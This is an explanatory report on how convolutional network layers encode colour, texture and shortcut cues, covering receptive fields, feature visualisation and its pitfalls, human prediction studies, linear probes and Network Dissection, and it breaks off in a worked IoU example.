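# How Features at Different Depths of Convolutional Networks Encode Colour, Texture and Shortcut Cues

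## What does it mean for a layer to encode colour, texture or a shortcut?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a label, such as "ladybird" or "shower curtain", by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of small numerical filters. Training adjusts the filters over many labelled examples until the network labels most of them correctly. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Their work inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, usually considered the first such network. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced the word "convolutional" in 1989 for a network that read handwritten zip codes.

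Training sets the filters, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. This is hard partly because a phrase like "this layer encodes colour" has several meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, with values from 0 to 255. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network slides the filter over the whole image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. This operation, called convolution, produces a new grid of numbers.

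The smallest possible filter covers a single pixel. Give it a weight of +1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue, and it subtracts the blue channel from the red. Here it is at work on an image of eight pixels:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (red, green, blue) | 200, 30, 20 | 180, 40, 30 | 120, 120, 120 | 20, 40, 220 |
| Red minus blue | 180 | 150 | 0 | −200 |
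| Bottom row (red, green, blue) | 210, 50, 40 | 90, 90, 90 | 250, 250, 250 | 30, 60, 200 |
| Red minus blue | 170 | 0 | 0 | −170 |

The filter gives zero for every grey or white pixel, however bright, so it responds to a colour and ignores brightness. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero, including the −200 and −170 from the blue pixels. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block of positions, which is 180 for the left block and 0 for the right. The result still shows that there is something red on the left, but no longer the exact position of the red pixels.

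This report calls one filter, applied at every position, a unit (many papers say "neuron" or "channel"). Real filters are bigger. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes VGG-M, a network whose first layer has 96 units. Each has a filter seven pixels wide and seven high over three colours, or 147 weights. The second layer's input is the 96 grids that the first layer produces, not the pixels. Each of its 256 units has a filter of five by five positions over 96 grids, or 2,400 weights, and can respond to a combination such as red on one side and a vertical edge on the other.

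Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large filter. Fu gives an example from the second layer of another network, AlexNet, where one unit combines two first-layer filters that respond most strongly to opposite contrasts. Their outputs would tend to cancel if negative values were kept, but ReLU sets those values to zero, so the unit responds almost identically to a square and to the same square with light and dark reversed.

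After the last convolutional layer, VGG-M has three fully connected layers, in which each output depends on every input. The last is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each label, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities.

### How much of the image a unit covers

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

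$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the window at step $i$ moves at a time.

VGG-M's first filters each cover a region of the image 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time. A pooling window three positions wide then adds two steps of 2 pixels, which widens the region to 11 pixels. That window moves two positions at a time, so neighbouring outputs are 4 pixels apart. The second layer's filters are five positions wide, so they add four steps of 4 pixels and bring the width to 27. After that layer's stride of two and another pooling window, the width is 43 pixels and the spacing is 16. Each remaining convolutional layer has filters three positions wide, so it adds two steps of 16 pixels, or 32. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) give the same widths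 in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*.

| VGG-M layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels wide) | Share of the 224-pixel image width |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 7 | 3% |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 | 12% |
| conv3 | 512 | 75 | 33% |
| conv4 | 512 | 107 | 48% |
| conv5 | 512 | 139 | 62% |

A region seven pixels wide can contain an edge or a spot of colour, and one 27 pixels wide can contain a patch of fur or a short curve. From conv3 onwards, the region is large enough for a face or a wheel. Even at conv5, it is too small to contain the full outline of an object that fills the frame.

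*Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes the receptive field as a "natural upper limit" on the size of a feature, so a conv5 unit can still respond to nothing but orange. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve, so the pixels that matter fill only a fraction of the nominal field. In later networks, the nominal field can be larger than the whole image, so it no longer limits feature size. Araujo and colleagues calculate a final width of 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, but 483 for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the usual input image.

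### The networks that recur

Most of the research concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version, from a 2012 competition, has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Five networks or families come up again and again:

- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and won that competition by a wide margin.
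- VGG (2014) is a family from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group; VGG-M has eight layers, and VGG-16 has sixteen, with small filters throughout.
- InceptionV1 (2014), or GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs.
- ResNet-50 (2015) has fifty layers in blocks, and each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.
- ConvNeXt (2022) is a convolutional network that borrows design and training habits from transformers, a rival architecture.

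### Colour, texture, shape and shortcuts

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, offer workable definitions. Colour is chromatic information regardless of layout, like the red of a ladybird. Texture is fine, repetitive surface pattern, like elephant hide. Local shape is the form of a part, such as the point of a cat's ear, and global shape is the outline of the whole cat. To separate local from global shape, they cut an image into a grid of tiles and shuffle them. A three-by-three grid destroys the outline but leaves many parts whole, while a six-by-six grid breaks up the parts as well.

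The boundary between texture and local shape is unclear. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) count small units that repeat across space as texture. One of their test sets consists of large letters built from small copies of another letter, so the "texture" in those images has a shape of its own. Burgert and colleagues point out a similar problem with a widely used set of test images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, because the surface also carries colours and pieces of contour. Some disagreements about texture are thus partly about how to define it.

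A shortcut is a different sort of thing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. Labelling a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it is an example. Other researchers define a shortcut by its lack of a causal link to the label, or by its fragility under tiny adversarial changes to the image, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Their own definition is comparative, and a toy dataset of coloured digits shows how it works. The task is to tell whether a digit is below five, and each digit is either red or green. Collect all pairs of images that differ in colour but belong to the same digit class, and all pairs that match in colour but differ in digit class.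 For each collection, compute a score $S$: how often the network gives both images the same label, minus how often the true labels agree. The shortcut bias is

$$\frac{S_{\text{digit}} - S_{\text{colour}}}{2}$$

where the subscript names the property that differs within the pair. A network that goes by colour alone splits every pair of the first kind, which it should not, and scores −1. It lumps together every pair of the second kind and scores +1. Its bias is 1. A network that goes by the digit scores zero on both collections and has no bias. Colour is then a shortcut relative to the digit, and the digit is the core feature, the one that still predicts the label when the shortcut is gone.

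These definitions don't restrict what a shortcut looks like, so the category overlaps with colour and texture. In the digits, the shortcut is a colour. A shortcut can also be a texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes earlier work in which models linked waffled patterns to waffle irons, which is reasonable, but also polka dots to shower curtains. Other shortcuts are objects or marks, such as the graffiti that accompanies freight cars in ImageNet. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites the graffiti case and adds the traces of JPEG compression, which people mostly cannot perceive.

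The same cue can be legitimate in one task and a shortcut in another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies domains where texture is the proper cue and the shortcuts lie in broad, gradual variation across the image. Removing that variation raised performance by up to 40% on data unlike the training set and by up to 10% on data like it. The second gain is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a shortcut, which assumes that the cue helps on familiar data. Inspecting a unit can show that it responds to water, but not whether that feature is a shortcut, which depends on the labels and the weights in later layers.

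### Present, readable, used

In the weakest sense, a layer encodes a cue if some procedure, however elaborate, could recover the cue from the layer's activations. This shows little about what the layer does, because any information it contains about the image was already in the pixels. Each layer computes its output from the output of earlier ones, and for any such chain $X \to Y \to Z$, the data processing inequality guarantees that $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of inferring what a system does from what can be decoded from it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that objects may be decodable from the retina, but it does not follow that the retina recognises them.

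Deeper layers tend to preserve less of the information they receive. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output using a linear decoder. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all of it in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding 1×1 filters. These figures are lower bounds, since more powerful decoders recovered more. They measure how much of each layer's own input can be recovered, not how much of the original photograph.

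A cue is readable when a simple decoder can extract it. The decoder is usually a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the difference between a cue being present and being readable by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the file. The dump contains at least as much information, but people can recognise the lion only in the photograph. In ResNet-50, their probes for the ImageNet category were wrong 99% of the time at the input and 31% of the time at the last block. The last block cannot contain more information about the category than the input, but it makes that information easier to extract. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation because they first pooled each channel to a single number, which left the probe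 with three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end.

A network uses a cue if changing the cue changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Suppose the red-minus-blue unit sits just before the final classifier, which gives it a weight of zero for every label. Anyone could still read redness from that unit, but switching it off would not change the output.

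A convolutional network's layers can encode an object's shape even when the network classifies by texture more often. Hermann and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People name the knife, so the shape is present in the pixels. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers picked the correct shape out of sixteen 77.9% of the time, and the correct texture 65.6% of the time. Yet when an AlexNet with the same kind of training classified such images, it gave the shape's label to 19.3% of them and the texture's label to 32.1%.

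The comparison slightly favours the probes, because only they had been trained on images of this kind. It also does not prove that AlexNet ignores shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish the cue that determines a network's answer when two cues conflict from the cues that recognition depends on in ordinary images. A network could depend heavily on shape in ordinary images and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

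Removing a cue from ordinary images tests that dependence more directly. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. So the network does use colour, though some of the rise may have occurred because grey images were unfamiliar to it. The test also doesn't show which layers are responsible.

A network can also use information that is hard to read from its activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. The computation depends on the information at every step, but no simple decoder would find it. They also describe a milder case, in which a small non-convolutional network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right every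 time. In its second-to-last layer, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%, so a search for the strongest signals there would find the easy property and could easily miss the hard one.

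## How does feature visualisation show what a unit responds to, and when does it mislead?

A first-layer unit's weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can view them as a small picture. A deeper unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units, so a picture of them would mean nothing to a viewer. In feature visualisation, researchers instead search for an image that makes the unit respond strongly, hoping that people will recognise what is in it.

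### Searching for the strongest response

The basic method, activation maximisation, works like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the trained network and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
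5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation has almost stopped rising.

Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Most versions also subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural, so the search is for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, $R(x)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With a step size $\eta$, each step is

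$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

The penalty can change what a viewer concludes, even for the one-pixel filter that subtracts blue from red. The filter's gradient is +1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue. Without a penalty, red rises to 255, blue falls to 0, and green keeps its value from the initial noise. The result is a speckle of reds, oranges and yellows, although the filter ignores green. A penalty on the squared distance of each value from the average grey moves green to its average, which turns the whole image orange. A viewer would reasonably call this an orange unit, even though the penalty produced the orange.

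Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used small, non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. After each step, they rescaled the image to keep its overall magnitude at the dataset average, instead of using a penalty. Most of the nine random starts they tried led to much the same pattern. This surprised them, because a function with so many nonlinear steps could easily have many separate peaks.

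Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They penalised squared pixel values, as in the orange example, and started from the average training image. They maximised a label's score before the softmax step rather than its probability, because the search can raise the probability just by lowering other labels' scores. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties to get clearer images at every layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published images for every unit of InceptionV1, and most later tests of reliability use their method. The core of the method has hardly changed, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update rule as Erhan and colleagues.

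For most of their images, Olah and colleagues maximised a unit's average activation over all positions. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that this makes the result insensitive to shifts by construction. Repeating the unit's preferred pattern across the image raises the average, and the repeated pattern looks like texture even if the unit responds to a single curve or eye.

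### Why the search finds noise

Without constraints, the search rarely produces a recognisable image and usually ends in high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues concede that they do not fully understand why. Part of the reason must be that the objective measures only activation, so the search can reach images unlike the photographs used in training, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an image alter the network's output.

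The network's architecture can also contribute a checkerboard pattern that is unrelated to what the unit responds to. VGG-M's 7-pixel filters move 2 pixels at a time, so the pixels along any row alternately fall under four filter positions and three. Each position adds to a pixel's gradient, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven, because only the largest value in each window passes gradient back. These differences can build up into a checkerboard over many optimisation steps.

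### How the remedies change colour and texture

The most direct way to reduce noise in the image is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at every optimisation step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also suppress real edges. Fur, mesh and fine stripes consist of rapid changes between pixels, so the visualisation of a unit that responds to a fine texture can show smooth blobs instead. A bilateral filter removes fewer real edges because it blurs within regions and preserves the boundaries between them.

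Another method is to move the image randomly. At each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard stops activating the unit when it moves, because it depends on exact alignment with the filters, but an eye still activates it. The movement probably makes the image less precise. If a unit responds only to stripes of one exact angle and width, the image has to be a compromise between the rotated and rescaled versions.

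The search can also be run in frequency space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, scaling them so that every frequency has equal energy and fine ripples no longer dominate each step. They also measured how the three colour channels vary together in the training images and adjusted the search to match. In photographs the channels tend to rise and fall together, so a step that raises red now raises green and blue a little as well. The image for a unit that responds to pure red would therefore tend to come out paler than in a search over raw pixels. In principle, changing coordinates doesn't change which image is best, but the search stops early, after 2,560 steps in their case, and they could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed it up or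 also lead it to different images.

A later method, MACO, fixes the strengths of the waves that make up an image at those of a typical photograph and searches only over their positions (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025, *VITAL*). Every image it produces therefore has the same mix of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit responds to.

Learned priors are the strongest constraint. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* searched only among images that a second network, a generator of realistic images, could produce. The results look almost real, but a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to the outline of a fox, a generator trained on photographs could still colour the fox orange and put grass behind it.

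Even with these remedies, a network can misclassify images made to visualise its own labels. Görgün and colleagues made visualisations for ImageNet labels and had the network that guided the search classify them. ResNet-50 assigned the intended label to 21% of the images made in frequency space and 29% of those made with MACO. For ConvNeXt, the figures were 60% and 66%. The search had raised the intended label's score, but irrelevant patterns in the images had apparently raised other labels' scores even more.

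Görgün and colleagues' own method, VITAL, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real photographs, instead of maximising activation. ResNet-50 labelled 99.9% of the resulting images correctly, and 58 participants found them easier to understand than those from older methods. Some of that success comes from the photographs, which already show what the label means. The photographs also introduce things that tend to appear with the object, such as grass around a bird. To limit this for inner units, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit under study.

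### Working from real images

Instead of synthesising images, some researchers collect the photographs that activate a unit most. These have real colours and textures, and researchers can also search the dataset for photographs that activate the unit moderately. However, it is hard to tell which part of a photograph the unit responds to. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, for example, so photographs alone may not show which of them activates the unit. Olah and colleagues consider this the main argument for synthetic images, which can separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it.

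Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deconvolution to try to isolate the part of a photograph that activates a unit. They ran the photograph through the network, kept one activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and worked backwards layer by layer to the pixels. To undo max pooling, they put each value back where the maximum had been, using positions recorded on the forward pass. They then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. They repeated this process for each unit's nine strongest activations. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background.

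To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a few photographs. When it covered the region that appeared in the projection, the unit's activity dropped sharply. The projections also revealed artefacts in a network with AlexNet's first-layer design, and a version with smaller filters and a smaller stride classified better. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the projection procedure is almost the same as computing the gradient of the unit's activation for a given photograph, apart from how it handles ReLU. Each projection therefore applies to a single photograph and partly reflects that photograph's details.

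Rafegas and colleagues average the photographs instead. For each unit in VGG-M, they crop the images to its receptive field, keep up to 100 crops that reach at least 70% of the unit's maximum activation, and compute what they call the neuron feature:

$$NF = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j I_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}$$

Here $I_j$ is a crop, $a_j$ is the activation it produces and $a_{\max}$ is the unit's highest activation on any image. Since every weight lies between 0.7 and 1, the result is close to a plain average.

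Averaging the crops needs no penalty or generator, and it brings out whatever they share at the same position. But it can distort colour. If a unit responds equally to red and yellow flowers, its average is orange. Averaging distorts texture more. If a unit responds to stripes wherever they fall, a given pixel is dark in one crop and light in the next, so the average tends towards flat grey. Rafegas and colleagues found that averages are more blurred when the crops vary more. A blurred average could mean that the unit responds to many different things, or to one texture in many positions.

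### Can people predict a unit's response?

If visualisations explain a unit, people who study them should be able to predict what activates it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from many layers of InceptionV1. Participants studied nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The images they studied were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or real photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline.

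Participants answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs, the baseline, and 82% of the time with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, experts did no better than lay people, and hand-picking units for clear visualisations rather than choosing them at random made no significant difference.

The task was deliberately easy, with the two new photographs chosen from opposite ends of the unit's range of responses. It also favours photographic references. If a unit responds to a bird's beak, the references and the correct answer may both contain grass, so a participant can match the grass without knowing that the unit responds to the beak.

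In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task to rule this out. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each one kind of reference image, or none.

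| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment: 9 strong and 9 weak references | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment: 9 strong and 9 weak references | 72% | 91% | – |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment: 1 strong reference | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

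With the covered photographs, synthetic images had no advantage over real ones, and neither helped much. Simple rules that ignore the unit, such as choosing the copy whose main object is less hidden, were right 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, which nearly give away the answer, and accuracy was no higher. The task may therefore be hard for reasons largely unrelated to the references. Still, they found no sign of the special causal insight that synthetic images are supposed to give.

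*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the easier task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, where guessing would give 50%. They could study the weakly activating references and eliminate the photograph that resembled them. The same tactic may account for some of the earlier scores of 82% and 92%. It cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, however, because participants also did better with photographs when they saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

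Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a response, or described the feature in words. The study used these tasks to test combinations of units, rather than single units, in six vision transformers. The model whose features participants described most confidently ranked last on the clicking task. A visualisation that seems clear may therefore still be misleading.

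### Do networks process visualisations like photographs?

If a visualisation of the "cat" output is to explain how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same inner units as photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in InceptionV1. They used Olah and colleagues' method to make visualisations for the network's labels, then correlated the activations from these images with those from photographs at every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label, and 0 is the similarity between two with different labels.

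In the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. A cat visualisation produced activations there that were no more like those of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph's were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers accept that low-level features may reasonably differ, but other work finds object parts in the middle layers, and they conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. They tested only visualisations of the final outputs, which come after every other layer. An image optimised for an early unit passes through fewer layers where its processing could diverge from a photograph's, so the result may not apply to it.

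Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network whose visualisations do not reflect its behaviour on ordinary images. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### What a maximum leaves out

The image that activates a unit most provides little information about how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues proved a strong version of this. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and has a rule for predicting the unit's response to every other image. For any such rule, there is a network that fits those facts exactly but differs from the prediction by at least half the unit's range on at least one image. In the worst case, then, the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint of the range. Participants in the prediction experiments did learn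 something from visualisations of ordinary trained networks. But images that activate a unit moderately need not resemble the one that activates it most, and Borowski and colleagues warn that a feature producing 70% of the maximum activation could go unnoticed.

A single image also can't show the variety of inputs that activate a unit. Cadena and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a striped patch in one position, while a complex cell responds to the stripes wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response is slightly stronger at one position than at the rest, although every position gives over 80% of the maximum. Activation maximisation finds only the strongest position, so it produces the same kind of picture for both cells.

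To recover the missing variety, Cadena and colleagues search for $n$ images at once and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $P$ is the image's probability under a model of natural images, $d$ is the distance between two images in the preceding layer's activations, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights. They use the smallest distance because the average would be high even if the images formed two tight clusters. In the VGG-19 layer conv3_1, they could at least double the smallest distance for every unit, and for some increase it a hundredfold, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. The sets revealed that some units respond to a texture at any position and others to a shape in one place.

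Olah and colleagues give an example in which generating several varied images for a unit changes the interpretation. The single image for unit 143 in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. A more varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For other units, the varied images show several unrelated things. Optimising the images to differ from one another can also add things the unit does not respond to, including eyes, so the images need to be checked against photographs.

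Repeating the search from new random starts is a weaker substitute, and the researcher must then choose which result to show. Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest activation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model of human brain responses and found that, for a face-selective region, the image with the clearest face was not the one with the highest activation. It recommends choosing by eye from several runs, though this favours images that match what the researcher expects.

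Inhibition is harder to show. One method is to search for images that minimise a unit's activation before ReLU. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) found that this works in InceptionV1's first layer, where a unit excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. In late layers, the most inhibiting images seem unrelated to the most exciting ones, and people could not learn to predict one from the other. Because ReLU discards negative values, training does not push extremely negative responses to be meaningful.

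Hamblin and colleagues suggest that inhibition matters when something else in the image excites the unit. For example, a duck's bill has much the same colour and curve as a banana, so a banana unit may need negative weights to avoid responding to ducks. The researchers therefore look for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. The duck image would be one of these, but a search for the images that activate the unit most would never find it, because the unit's activation is near zero.

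## How do probes and unit labels measure what a layer contains?

A person has to interpret a feature visualisation, whereas linear probes and Network Dissection produce scores measured over thousands of labelled images. A probe takes a whole layer's activations as input, while Network Dissection tests whether one unit's activity coincides with a named concept, such as grass or a wheel.

### Training a linear probe

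Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run labelled images through it and record one layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations.
4. Test the classifier on new images.

For a layer $k$ with activations $h_k$, Alain and Bengio use the classifier

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

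where $W$ has one row of weights for each label and $b$ has one constant for each. Training adjusts only these numbers. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. The labels can be the network's own categories or any other property, such as colour or shape.

ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks, in four groups with increasing numbers of channels. Alain and Bengio trained a probe for the ImageNet category after each block:

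| Blocks | Channels | Error after the group's first block | Error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. Training directly optimises the network to make the categories linearly separable only at the final layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

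The deeper probes also had more inputs, one per channel, but this can explain only part of the improvement. The falls within groups, where the number of channels is constant, add up to 53 points, while the three transitions where the number doubles account for only 10.

### What a probe's score has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on raw pixels. If that classifier can already predict a property, a probe's success on a layer doesn't show that the network made the property linearly decodable.

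An untrained network with the same architecture is a stricter baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by ReLU produce many nonlinear combinations of the pixels, and some of these happen to separate the digits. Random filters also preserve much of the colour information in an image, so a high probe score for colour in a first layer is not evidence that the layer learned to encode colour during training.

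*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is widespread. Probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result in neuroscience, where researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted social emotions.

Large layers are also difficult to probe. After ResNet-50's fourth block, each image has 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, or 401,408 numbers. A probe for 1,000 labels would need about 400 million weights, and ImageNet has only about 1.2 million training images, so the probe could easily overfit. Pooling each channel solves this but discards position, so it may hide global shape, which depends on where the parts are. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio instead gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen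 activations. That was a quarter of the activations at some points in the network and less than 1% at others, and they concluded that there was no simple fair solution.

A large probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for language models, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is then

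$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe's selectivity is unrelated to the selectivity indices that describe single units. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe used. It does not show that the property is absent.

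This control is hard to apply to photographs. Words recur across training and test sentences, but every test photograph is new, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would score at chance on the test images however much it had memorised. Shuffled labels can still show whether the probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of the training images. If it does, only its accuracy on new images counts as evidence of what the layer contains.

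### Network Dissection

A probe combines all of a layer's units, so it does not show what any one of them responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to label units automatically. The researchers assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies, though texture and scene labels cover whole images. Every pixel is also labelled with one of eleven colour names.

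For each unit, the method works like this:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, the grid of its activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region that reaches the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the labelled region for every concept.

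The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together. For unit $k$ and concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's active region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector for it if the score is above 0.04.

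Suppose the images contain a million pixels in total, and a unit is active at 5,000 of them. Grass covers 20,000 pixels, and 3,000 of the active pixels fall on grass. Then

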